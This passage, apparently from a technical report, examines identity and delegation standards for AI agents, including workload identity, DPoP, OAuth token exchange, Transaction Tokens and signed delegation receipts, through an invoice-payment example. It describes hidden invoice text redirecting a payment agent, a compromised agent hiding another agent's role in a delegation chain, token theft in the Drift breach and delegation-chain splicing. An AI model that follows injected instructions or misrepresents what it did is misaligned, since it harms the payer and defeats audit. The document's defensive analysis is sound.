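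The case for AIMS is that its parts already exist and companies already use them at scale. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article from people behind the draft, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Most people who spoke about the draft at the July 2026 WIMSE meeting supported it. According to the IETF minutes, though, one participant opposed adoption on the grounds that the draft conflated definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret would count. The question seems fair for an agent that a customer sets up on somebody else's platform, since that agent may have no process of its own for a helper to inspect.

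### What copied tokens allowed in the Salesloft Drift thefts

Static keys are still common among the tools that agents use. In a 2025 survey of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, the security company Astrix found that 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. IAMDevBox (2026) repeats these figures in its argument for AIMS. Astrix sells products for managing such keys. A count of projects is also a poor measure of use, because a few popular servers may account for most of it.

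Moving to OAuth doesn't solve the problem if the tokens are bearer tokens. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' data in Salesforce and other services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded material from its repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the tokens.

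From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers mainly searched the data for further secrets, such as keys to Amazon and Snowflake accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). They did not need a flaw in the core Salesforce platform, because each request contained a valid bearer token, which is the same string no matter who sends it.

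Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) warned in a 28 August update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers had also compromised tokens for integrations other than Salesforce. They advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

A *sender-constrained token* works only if the sender proves that it holds a particular cryptographic key. If the customers' services had required such tokens, copies alone would have been useless. But the attackers were inside Drift's environment and might have found the private keys there too. Protection is much stronger if the private key sits in a hardware module or a separate signing service that never releases it. An intruder could still request signatures, but only while they had access to Drift's systems. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware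 protection where it is available but do not require it.

### Binding a token to a certificate

When Alice's browser connects to the bank over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the bank presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. RFC 8705, which the IETF published in 2020, uses mutual TLS to constrain OAuth tokens.

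The payment agent first connects to the authorization server with its certificate. The server adds a hash of that certificate to the access token, in a confirmation claim (`cnf`):

```
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "hT4kQ9..." }
```

When the agent calls the bank's payment interface, it again uses mutual TLS. The bank hashes the agent's certificate from the connection and compares the result with the value in the token. A thief who copies the token and the certificate but not the private key cannot sign the opening exchange, so the connection fails.

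SPIRE certificates work for this, but each rotation produces a new certificate with a different hash, so the agent has to obtain a new access token every time.

Proxies are a bigger problem. A large service usually has a load balancer or gateway in front that ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the program behind it. That program has no direct evidence of the client's key and must rely on the gateway to pass on the certificate. Kasselman and colleagues advise authenticating within the request where such intermediaries or serverless platforms interfere with TLS authentication.

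### One DPoP request, step by step

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9449, adds proof of key possession to OAuth. The client signs a proof for every request, and proxies can forward it unchanged.

The payment agent generates a key pair and sends a first proof when it asks the authorization server for an access token. The server puts a hash of the public key in the token as `cnf.jkt`. At 10:42:07 the agent then sends this to the bank, with long values shortened:

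```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.bank.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOi...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOi...

{"invoice": "4471", "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

The `Authorization` line holds the access token, and the `DPoP` line holds the proof. The proof is itself a JWT. It decodes to a header and a set of claims:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tF...", "y": "9VE4..." }
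}
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796121727,
  "ath": "fUHy..."
}
```

The bank verifies the access token as usual and then checks the proof:

1. The signature verifies with the public key in `jwk`.
2. The hash of that key equals `cnf.jkt` in the access token.
3. The method (`htm`) and address (`htu`) match the request that arrived.
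4. The creation time (`iat`) is recent.
5. The bank has not already accepted a proof with this identifier (`jti`).
6. The hash in `ath` matches the access token in the request.

A thief who finds the access token in a log cannot produce a matching proof. If the thief substitutes their own key pair, the signature verifies but step 2 fails. A thief who copies the entire request can replay it only at the same address and for a short time. The `jti` check blocks this replay too if the bank has already processed the original and all its servers share one list of used identifiers.

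But the signature doesn't cover the request body. A compromised gateway that decrypts the traffic could change 1,840 to 8,140, and the bank would still accept the proof. The address in `htu` also leaves out the query string, so an amount sent there could be changed in the same way.

The agent's clock supplies each proof's creation time (`iat`), so an attacker who briefly controls the payment agent can also have it sign proofs with future times and use them, along with the access token, after losing control. RFC 9449 lets the server counter this by issuing an unpredictable value, a nonce, that the client must include in its next proof. Neither the nonce nor mutual TLS helps against an attacker who has the private key. They also don't help when hidden text in an invoice has changed the payee, because the legitimate agent signs the bad request itself.

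### Workload identity tokens and their proofs

A DPoP proof shows that the sender has the right key, but it doesn't name the software that has it. The WIMSE group's *Workload Identity Token* (WIT) does. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, a working-group draft with text from June, define it as a JWT in which an identity server ties one workload identifier to one public key. For the payment agent it might contain:

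```
{
  "iss": "https://identity.company.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts/payment-agent",
  "exp": 1796123400,
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
                    "alg": "EdDSA", "x": "1CXX..." } }
}
```

A WIT typically lasts for hours, and the draft prohibits using it as a bearer token. Each time the agent presents it, the agent must also prove that it has the private key. One way is a *Workload Proof Token* (WPT), which lasts for minutes or seconds. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, define it in another working-group draft, now at version 02 from August. If the payment agent wanted to post an entry to the company's ledger, its proof might contain:

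```
{
  "aud": "https://ledger.company.example/entries",
  "exp": 1796121787,
  "jti": "7Kq2dM...",
  "wth": "X9wi..."
}
```

The hash in `wth` ties the proof to one WIT. The ledger verifies the WIT with the identity server's public key, then verifies the proof with the agent's public key, which it takes from the WIT. The ledger must already have the identity server's key from a trusted configuration. If it fetched the key from an address in the token, an attacker could set up an identity server and issue a token in the payment agent's name.

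Version 02 puts the proof in the `Authorization` header, which can hold only one credential, so the agent cannot send a bearer token there too. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend this restriction, because if the ledger accepted a bearer token to authenticate the caller, the request would be only as secure as its weakest credential. Information about Alice can go in a transaction token, which is short-lived, covers one transaction and has its own header. The proof then includes a hash of that token, so nobody can swap in one that names Ben.

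Details like this are still changing. Version 03 of AIMS, from July, describes sending the proof in a header named `Workload-Proof-Token`. A server built from the August draft doesn't read that header, so it would miss the proof from a client that followed version 03.

Like DPoP, the WPT doesn't sign the body. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that it offers no protection against an actively malicious intermediary. The working group's other method, described in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), uses the WIT's key to sign parts of the HTTP message, including the method, the target and a digest of the body. Changing the payment amount would therefore make verification fail. This looks like the better choice for payments, though it requires more complicated software at both ends.

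At the July meeting, Brian Campbell, an author of both token drafts, said that WIMSE applies inside the trust domain and OAuth outside it. On that view, the payment agent would use its WIT with the company's ledger and a DPoP-bound access token with the bank.

### A thousand copies, a ten-second sub-agent and a laptop

At the end of the month, the company runs a thousand copies of the payment agent from the same container image. All match the registration entry and receive the same SPIFFE ID. Since the SPIRE helper caches one certificate per entry, copies on the same machine also receive the same private key. The bank can be sure it is dealing with the payment agent, but it can't tell from the SPIFFE ID which copy sent a request. If one copy reads a poisoned invoice, the bank can't block that copy by its identity without blocking the other 999.

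The company could instead write one entry per container and select on each container's unique ID, but it would then have to create and delete a thousand entries as containers started and stopped. Alternatively, the containers could share an identity, with a run number recorded elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues require each credential to contain only the identifier needed for the access decision, and suggest using the token's own identifier, an additional claim or a separate credential for everything else. The run number should come from the system that started the container, because a compromised copy could otherwise report another copy's number.

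Suppose the invoice agent creates a sub-agent that reads one attachment and finishes in ten seconds. If the sub-agent runs in a new container of a type that an administrator has already registered, the helper can return a cached certificate almost immediately. A registration entry created just for this sub-agent would first have to reach the helper from the SPIRE server, which could take much of the ten seconds.

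Often a sub-agent is just a series of model calls inside the parent's process, with different instructions. The kernel reports one process, so the helper can give only one identity. Karthik Rampalli told the WIMSE group in July that sub-agents act with the orchestrating agent's credentials, so the service attributes every request to the orchestrator. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Inside one process, the sub-agent's code can call the same signing function as the parent's, and the proof will be valid. To give the sub-agent its own identity, the company has to run it in a separate process, or have an issuer sign a separate credential for it and keep the parent's key out of its reach.

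The laptop is the hardest case. SPIRE can identify the laptop from a key in a security chip or a single-use token that an administrator supplies, but identifying the agent on it is harder. On a Unix system, the helper can check the calling process's user ID, group ID and file path. If the agent runs under Alice's account, it has the same user ID as her browser and any malware she has downloaded. The file path may not help either, because for an agent written in Python it can be the path of the Python interpreter, which also runs other Python programs. Programs under one account can often read each other's files, so they lack the isolation that SPIFFE assumes.

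In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, an individual draft that expired on 1 September, Ni and Liu (2026) propose a credential that names both the agent and its owner. On a laptop, the agent would request the credential and Alice would sign the request with a hardware security key. The identity server would check her signature before issuing the credential. Ni and Liu acknowledge that a rogue agent might manipulate her into signing. Her signature would also show only that she approved the agent when it obtained the credential, and another program under her account might still be able to use the credential. Running the agent under a separate account or in a container, as NIST recommends for other reasons, gives the helper something distinctive to check and restores some of the isolation.

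### Software, configuration or instance

All three cases depend on what the identifier refers to, and the standards have not been consistent about this. SPIFFE defines a workload as software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, possibly with many running instances. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defines it as one running instance. By July 2026, the draft had added a distinction between a workload and a workload instance.

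In practice, the identifier refers to whatever the selectors check. If they check a service account, the identifier refers to a place in the company's deployment, and any code an administrator puts there gets the same identifier. Checking an image digest narrows it to one build of the software, and checking a container ID narrows it to one instance.

Configuration matters more for AI agents than for most programs because so much of their behaviour depends on text. Suppose that at 10:30 somebody deletes the payment agent's instruction to compare account numbers with the supplier register. If the agent loads its instructions from a database, its image, service account and SPIFFE ID stay the same, so the payment at 10:42 has the same identity as one made the day before. The identity also stays the same if an outside provider replaces the model.

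The company could build the instructions and the list of tools into the image and select on its digest. Every edit would then require a new image and a new registration entry, which would slow development but give somebody a chance to review the change. AIMS allows the identity system to consider configuration when deciding whether to issue a credential and what to put in it, but does not require any particular check. The digest would still not cover anything the agent learns while running, such as a claim in a saved summary that Ben is a developer.

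A stable name for the software is probably the right basis for the bank's policy, because a rule that refers to one container is out of date as soon as that container stops. *Workload Authorization Grant*, a draft by Carleton (2026), likewise gives each agent on a hosting platform an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns. The company can log the run number and a hash of the instructions next to the software's name. An investigator could then establish that the 10:42 payment came from run 93 and that its instructions no longer mentioned the supplier register.

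## Signed delegation tokens

Workload identity lets the bank establish that the payment agent sent the request at 10:42. The agent could use the same key to send a payment that nobody had asked for, so the bank also needs evidence that Alice passed on her authority. A delegation token can provide it. A complete one for invoice 4471 would contain:

- the delegator, whose authority it is (Alice);
- the delegate, who may use that authority (the invoice agent);
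- the permitted actions (paying 1,840 euros to this supplier);
- the audience (the bank's payment interface);
- the expiry (10:50);
- whether the delegate may pass the authority on, and to whom (only to the payment agent).

If a delegation token doesn't name a delegate, any program with a copy can use it. If it doesn't specify whether the holder may pass it on, someone has to decide that at every handoff.

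The bank must also decide whose signature to accept. In OAuth, an authorization server signs. Two newer proposals have Alice sign instead, which changes whom the bank must trust and who must keep a signing key safe.

### Exchanging Alice's token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a request in which a client sends an authorization server one or two tokens and receives a new one. The *subject token* represents the party on whose behalf the client is asking. The optional *actor token* represents the party that will act. We assume that Alice's company runs the authorization server and that the bank accepts its tokens.

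The subject token is about Alice:

```
{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "company-as",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796122200,
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The `may_act` claim names a party that is eligible to act for her. The invoice agent also has a token about itself, with `invoice-agent` as the subject. It sends both to the server (shown here without the encoding that a web request needs):

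```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: as.company.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=payment-agent
&scope=payments:create
&subject_token=(Alice's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&actor_token=(the invoice agent's token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The server authenticates the agent, validates both tokens and checks that the actor's subject matches `may_act`. If its policy allows the exchange, it returns a token with these claims:

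```
{
  "iss": "company-as",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payment-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796122200,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

The subject comes from Alice's token and the actor (`act`) from the agent's. The server left out the permission to read invoices, which the agent didn't request, and named the payment agent as the next party that may act for Alice.

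Delegation depends on the actor token. If the agent sends only Alice's token, the server can return a new token with `alice` as the subject and no `act` claim. This is impersonation, even though the agent never had her password.

RFC 8693 leaves most of the policy to whoever runs the server. `may_act`, the check against it and client authentication are all optional, although Jones and colleagues warn that without client authentication, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. An exchange also leaves the old tokens valid, and later changes to them need not affect the new one. If the company revokes Alice's token at 10:45, the agent's token may still work until 10:50.

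The scope `payments:create` covers payments in general, which is much broader than what Alice asked for. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), could be used to specify the payee and the amount. Without something like it, the token shows that the agent may pay on Alice's behalf, but not that she wanted this invoice paid.

### The payment agent as a nested actor

The invoice agent hands the task to the payment agent and sends the new token with it. The payment agent presents that token as the subject token, adds an actor token of its own, and asks for a token that the bank will accept. The server returns:

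```
{
  "iss": "company-as",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796122200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The server can also add a `cnf` claim so that the token works only with the payment agent's key.

When the bank decides whether to allow the payment, RFC 8693 requires it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The bank can therefore apply Alice's spending limit and any rule about the payment agent, and it can log the invoice agent's name. If the bank learns that an attacker has taken over the invoice agent, it still isn't supposed to reject a token for naming that agent in its inner claim. The company's authorization server would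 have to stop issuing such tokens.

This restriction is inconvenient, but the bank has no evidence that the invoice agent took part except the authorization server's record, and the RFC has no detailed rules for how a server should preserve or validate that record over several exchanges. If the inner claim were missing, the bank still could not conclude that Alice had dealt with the payment agent directly.

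### Transaction Tokens inside the company

Before the payment reaches the bank, Alice's request passes through several of the company's own programs, such as the supplier register and the ledger. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that these programs pass along one short-lived token describing the original request, instead of each exchanging tokens again. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, and version 11 is dated 30 July 2026. The draft's status page shows working-group consensus and a December 2026 target for sending it to the IETF's approval body.

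Each trust domain has one logical *Transaction Token Service*. When Alice clicks "pay", the accounting system's gateway sends her token and the details of the request to this service. The service authenticates the gateway, checks that it may start such a transaction, and signs something like this:

```
{
  "iat": 1796121690,
  "exp": 1796121810,
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "c41f09d2",
  "sub": "alice",
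  "req_wl": "accounting-gateway",
  "scope": "invoice.pay",
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "192.0.2.18", "authn": "mfa" },
  "tctx": { "action": "pay", "invoice": "4471",
            "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

The transaction identifier (`txn`) lets an auditor find every log entry for the request. The requesting workload (`req_wl`) is the gateway. The request context (`rctx`) describes the circumstances of the request, and the transaction context (`tctx`) holds the details that must not change. The gateway then calls the invoice agent with the token in a header named `Txn-Token`. Every workload along the way verifies the token's signature, trust domain and expiry, and passes the token on unchanged.

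If hidden text in the invoice later causes the model to attempt a payment of 8,140 euros, the ledger can compare that amount with `tctx` and reject the payment. This works because the gateway supplied the amount before any model read the invoice. If the invoice agent had supplied it, the service would have signed whatever amount the model produced. Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest a policy that allows a gateway, but not a downstream service, to obtain a token containing a transaction amount.

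Starting a transaction is itself a sensitive power. The draft allows a workload without an incoming token, such as the nightly payment run, to submit a subject that is self-signed or unsigned, and that subject can be a particular user. If the token service let the invoice agent do this, an attacker who controlled the agent could start a transaction in the finance director's name. Only the service's policy on which workloads may name which users would prevent this.

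A Transaction Token doesn't prove who is calling, so each workload still authenticates with its own identity. The token can also be replayed. A workload can store the `txn` values it has seen and reject repeats, but copies of a workload that share no storage can't do this reliably. The main protection is a lifetime of minutes or less, which suits ordinary web services better than an agent that waits an hour for someone's approval. The token service may replace a token only before it expires. After that, the agent would have to begin a new transaction with a new identifier, and someone would have to record that the two transactions are related.

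The base format also has no field for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft at version 02, puts the agent in `act` and the principal in `sub`. Neither the base token nor this one works at the bank, because the audience for both is the company's own trust domain.

### A delegation token that Alice signs

In all of this, the company can create a valid delegation from Alice without involving her. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a scheme in which it can't. Alice logs in to an OpenID Connect login service and registers her agent there. The agent then uses three tokens:

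- The *user ID token* is the ordinary one from Alice's login, and the login service signs it.
- The *agent ID token* identifies the invoice agent. It can include documentation of the agent's capabilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token* authorizes that agent to act for Alice, and she signs it herself.

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. In the notation used earlier for signatures, with H for a hash function:

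```
D = (H(user ID token), H(agent ID token), scope, expiry)
σ = Sign(sk_alice, D)
```

The bank verifies σ with Alice's public key, recomputes both hashes, and checks the scope and expiry. A different agent would have a different ID token, so its hash would not match. The delegation token can also contain a summary of the agent's goal or an address for audit logs.

Applying this to Alice's payment raises two practical problems. An ordinary ID token doesn't contain the user's public key, so the login service would also have to confirm which key is Alice's. South and colleagues also want the service receiving a delegation token to check that it refers to a valid ID token, but Alice's expired at 09:10, five minutes after she logged in. She would have to get a new one before the payment, or the bank would have to accept an expired token as evidence of who she was.

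They also have Alice describe the limits in plain language, which is easy for her to write. But a model may interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts, so they have a model translate her description into a structured policy, which she corrects and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. Alice could still approve a bad translation if she doesn't read it closely.

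### Signing before the agent runs

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) focuses more on the *operator*, the organisation that builds and deploys the agent. An operator can change an agent's instructions after a user has agreed to let it act, and the operator's own logs may be the only record of what the user agreed to. Nelson's individual draft (version 10, 13 June 2026) therefore requires the user to sign a *delegation receipt*, which is stored in a public log before the agent takes any action. Entries can be added to the log but not changed.

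With some fields left out, Alice's might look like this:

```
{
  "scope": {
    "allowedActions": [
      { "operation": "execute", "resource": "payments/invoice-4471" }
    ],
    "deniedActions": []
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:write:supplier-register"],
  "timeWindow": { "notBefore": "2026-12-01T10:25:00Z",
                  "notAfter": "2026-12-01T10:50:00Z" },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:5b1e...",
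  "publicKey": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "p0Vd..." },
  "signature": "kR8s..."
}
```

Anything outside the allowed actions is forbidden by default, and the operator can't override the boundaries. The instruction hash is used to detect changes to the instructions after signing. If Alice had signed this receipt at 10:25, before somebody deleted the instruction to compare account numbers at 10:30, the hash would no longer have matched at 10:42, and the agent should have stopped. Optional fields are used to detect changes to the model and its tool descriptions in the same way.

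Nelson's claim that the public log makes any departure from the instructions provable "without additional trust assumptions" seems too strong. The log can prove which hash Alice signed, but somebody has to observe which instructions the model received at 10:42. If the operator's software computes the second hash, a dishonest operator can give it the old text while running the model on the new text. The draft has an optional field that ties a receipt to a measurement from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. This would help, but it requires trusting the hardware and the software inside it.

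The receipt's required fields also omit several items from the list at the start of this section. They contain Alice's public key but not her name, so a service needs another trusted record to connect the two. They don't include an identifier for the agent or for the service that should accept the receipt. Nelson presents the protocol as a complement to workload identity and token exchange, and the bank would need both.

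The invoice agent can pass authority to the payment agent without Alice signing again. It creates a sub-receipt that refers to Alice's receipt and signs the link between the two with its own key. The verifier then checks that the sub-receipt's scope fits within Alice's.

### Keys, operators and consent

With issuer signing, anyone who steals the authorization server's key can delegate on behalf of every employee, but specialists can guard the key and replace it on a schedule. With user signing, a stolen key exposes one person, but the company must issue a key to everyone in accounts, help people who lose theirs, and keep old public keys so that past signatures can still be verified. If the agent runs on Alice's laptop under her account, her key should be in a device that she must touch before it signs.

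Reliance on the operator matters more when the agent uses the user's own authority than when it uses the operator's. Alice's right to spend the money comes from her employer. If the employer's server issues a delegation without her, the bank has still received an instruction from its customer, although the log wrongly records Alice as involved. When a consumer lets an outside company's agent use a personal account, the company and the consumer may later disagree about what the consumer allowed, and a token that the company could have issued alone does little to settle the dispute. User signing seems justified in that case, and harder to justify inside one company.

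A token from the authorization server shows that its policy allowed the exchange. The policy may have relied on a consent screen that Alice clicked months ago. Her own signature is better evidence of consent because it covers particular limits at a particular time, but it can't show that she understood them. A compromised program could display 1,840 euros and ask her device to sign for 8,140. South and colleagues share NIST's concern that frequent prompts lead people to approve out of habit.

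Nelson tries to make the request easier to judge. The agent first simulates the task in a sandbox with no access to real resources, and the software records what the agent tries to use. Alice then reviews a plain-language summary and signs for what she accepts. This should produce a more realistic scope than a guess, but an agent can behave differently on the next invoice, especially if it contains hidden instructions. For a payment run that starts at midnight, Alice would also have to sign in advance for invoices she hasn't seen.

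### Dropping a link

Longer chains give an agent in the middle opportunities to misrepresent what happened. For example, if the payment agent is trying to hide the invoice agent's involvement, it can't delete the inner `act` claim from its token without invalidating the signature, but it can try to obtain a token that never had the claim.

The payment agent could find Alice's original token and exchange that instead of the one the invoice agent sent. That token's `may_act` claim names only the invoice agent, so a server that enforces the claim will refuse the exchange. The payment agent could also leave out its actor token to try to get an impersonation token, but the server can refuse to issue such tokens to agents. If the payment agent skips the exchange and sends the bank the token it received, that token will have the wrong audience.

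A server can also lose the delegation history by accident, because RFC 8693 permits nested actors but does not require servers to keep them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft at version 01 from June, defines six profiles for preserving and validating the actor chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), also from June, keeps `act` for decisions about the current request and adds a separate `delegation_chain` claim for the full history.

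Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, had proposed a claim of the same name. Despite the title, this is one person's proposal and not an OpenID standard. Each step in its chain records who delegated, who received the authority, when, with what scope, and which server issued or validated the step. The recipient of one step must be the delegator of the next:

```
alice         → invoice-agent
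invoice-agent → payment-agent
payment-agent → receipt-agent
```

If the middle line is missing, the other two don't connect, and the service rejects the chain. If the last line is missing, the rest is still a valid chain, so the service must also check that the final recipient is the party making the request. The steps don't have to be signed individually. If they aren't, the service can check the sequence for inconsistencies in the issuer's account but can't confirm that the account is true.

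### Widening the scope or extending the expiry

Suppose the invoice agent's token permits only `invoices:read`, and the payment agent asks the server to exchange it for one with `payments:create`. RFC 8693 has no general rule that the new token's scope or lifetime must fit within the old one's, so both depend on the server's policy. In the RFC's delegation example, the new token expires 59 minutes later than the two tokens the client exchanged for it.

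Tulshibagwale and colleagues are stricter about scope. The token service must not issue a token with more scope than the original had, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine the original scope. A replacement token can't expand the permitted actions or change the subject, audience or transaction identifier. Comparing scopes can still require judgement because the company may use different scope names internally, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether `invoice.pay` is no broader than `payments:create`. The draft lets a Transaction Token outlive the token it came from if the service's policy permits.

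Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, an individual draft at version 01 from September, removes most of this discretion. Every link in the chain contains a scope S, an expiry E and a set of conditions called a *floor*, such as how old a credential must be. For each link i after the first, the verifier checks that

```
S(i) ⊆ S(i−1)
E(i) ≤ E(i−1)
floor(i) is at least as strict as floor(i−1)
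```

If any link fails, the verifier rejects the entire chain. Checking only the last link would not be enough, because an earlier agent might have given itself more authority and then passed on a smaller part of it. The verifier must also set a maximum chain length, so that nobody can make it process an endless chain.

The scope comparison is deliberately crude. Scopes are sets of strings, and a link can include a string only if its parent contains exactly the same one. This prevents disagreements between verifiers over how to interpret wildcards. But an agent that holds `payments:create` can't narrow it to `payments:create:4471`, because the agent's own link doesn't contain that second string. Alice's link would have to list every specific permission that any later agent might need. Macaroons, an older kind of token, allow finer narrowing because any holder can add conditions.

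Narrowing a credential also doesn't weaken the original. After the invoice agent gives the payment agent a smaller permission, it still holds the larger one, so an attacker who takes over the invoice agent gets the larger permission too. Hassan acknowledges this and offers no fix within the profile, but points to another draft's mitigations, including short lifetimes and tying each credential to its holder.

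### Pairing Alice with an unrelated agent

Say the company also has a treasury agent, which works for the finance director and may pay without a second approval. An attacker who controls the invoice agent finds the treasury agent's actor token in a log. The attacker sends the authorization server the token that the invoice agent holds for Alice, together with the treasury agent's token. Both are genuine, and a server that checks them separately might return:

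```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "treasury-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The signature is valid, but Alice never dealt with the treasury agent. If the bank waives the second approval whenever the treasury agent is the actor, the attacker avoids that approval. The log will also list the wrong agent as the actor.

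*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 write-up, describes this attack and rates it critical for systems that use the chain in authorization or audits. Its evidence is a reading of the specification and hypothetical cases in a hospital, a shared software platform and a deployment system, with no test against a running server. Chiradeep Chhaya (2026), who brought the attack to the OAuth mailing list, knew of no mainstream authorization server that checked the integrity of delegation chains.

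The false pairing is between the subject and the *current* actor, the two things the bank is allowed to rely on, so it doesn't help to defend the RFC by saying that nested actors are only informational. A better defence is that the server approved the pairing when it issued the token, so the fault lies in the server's policy. That leaves open what the policy should check.

Enforcing `may_act` would stop the attack, since the invoice agent's token lists only the payment agent as the next actor. Chhaya recommends also requiring the subject token's audience to match the actor token's subject. The audience here is `payment-agent`, so the treasury agent's token fails that check too. If the server also requires the requester to prove it holds the key tied to the actor token, an attacker can't use a copy of that token taken from a log. An attacker who also controls the treasury agent could still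 provide the proof.

Taken literally, the audience rule would reject the first exchange in Alice's example and the delegation example in RFC 8693, because the subject token's audience in both is the authorization server. The rule also fails when the audience names a service but the actor token names one running copy of it. The attacker may also be able to get around the rule by first asking the server for a token addressed to the treasury agent. If the server grants that request without checking whether the invoice agent may delegate to the treasury agent, the next exchange passes the audience check.

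Participants on the mailing list disagreed about whether to make such checks compulsory. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a draft about agents acting for users, agreed that the missing connection between the two tokens was a weakness. But an agent may not know which sub-agents it needs until it is partway through a task, so a complete list in `may_act` could be impractical. Dissanayaka described an alternative in which the server obtains consent for each new delegation as it arises. Chhaya supported this but noted that every handoff would then require a call to the server, so an outage would stop all delegation between agents.

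Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services, also an author of the AIMS draft, argued that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each authorization server. Lombardo favoured more security guidance over new mandatory rules, and thought a standard for actor chains belonged in a separate draft. A full chain also discloses past interactions, which not every company will want to reveal. Lombardo also objected to the write-up's main real-world precedent, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, because it came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to. Chhaya conceded the connection was weaker than first presented, and narrowed the request to naming the attacks in a specification so that developers would know to consider them.

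*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April, takes a position similar to Lombardo's. It proposes a common structure for `act` in several kinds of token and lets each deployment decide who may act for whom. That flexibility is useful for an agent that must find specialists while it works. Alice's company has two agents that always do the same jobs in the same order, so it can list both in advance and reject every other pairing.

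## Delegation between organisations

Alice's company can list its two agents in advance because it runs the authorization server that checks the list. The token exchange also relied on the bank accepting that server's tokens, and many services won't accept tokens from another organisation's server. A bank that runs its own authorization server can't inspect the company's containers or watch Alice log in. It learns about her and the agent only from statements signed by others, so it has to decide whose statements to believe, and on which subjects.

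Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft from August, divides the problem into acquisition and binding. *Acquisition* means obtaining the public key that verifies another organisation's statements, which software can do by downloading a file. *Binding* means establishing that the key belongs to the real organisation it is supposed to represent. Somebody has to do this at some point, and no protocol removes that step. The bank could do it when the company opens its account, since it has to check who the company is anyway.

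### A login service vouches for Alice

Suppose the company's staff sign in to the bank's business portal through their employer's login service (single sign-on). The bank already trusts that service to identify employees. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends this trust from logins to API calls. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft, also known as Cross-App Access. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November.

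In OAuth, a *grant* is something that a client exchanges for an access token. For Alice's payment, the exchange would run as follows:

1. Alice logs in at 09:05, and the login service gives the accounting system an ID token and a refresh token.
2. At 10:41 the accounting system asks the login service for a grant addressed to the bank's authorization server. The request uses the RFC 8693 format, normally with the ID token as the subject token. Alice's expired at 09:10, so the system sends the refresh token, which the draft permits login services to accept.
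3. The login service checks whether company policy lets this application reach the bank for Alice, and signs the grant.
4. The accounting system presents the grant to the bank's authorization server, which verifies it, finds Alice in its own user records and applies its own policy. The server then issues an access token, possibly with less access than the system requested.
5. The payment agent calls the payment interface with that access token.

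The grant might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://auth.bank.example",
  "client_id": "company-accounting",
  "jti": "b81e07...",
  "iat": 1796121690,
  "exp": 1796121990,
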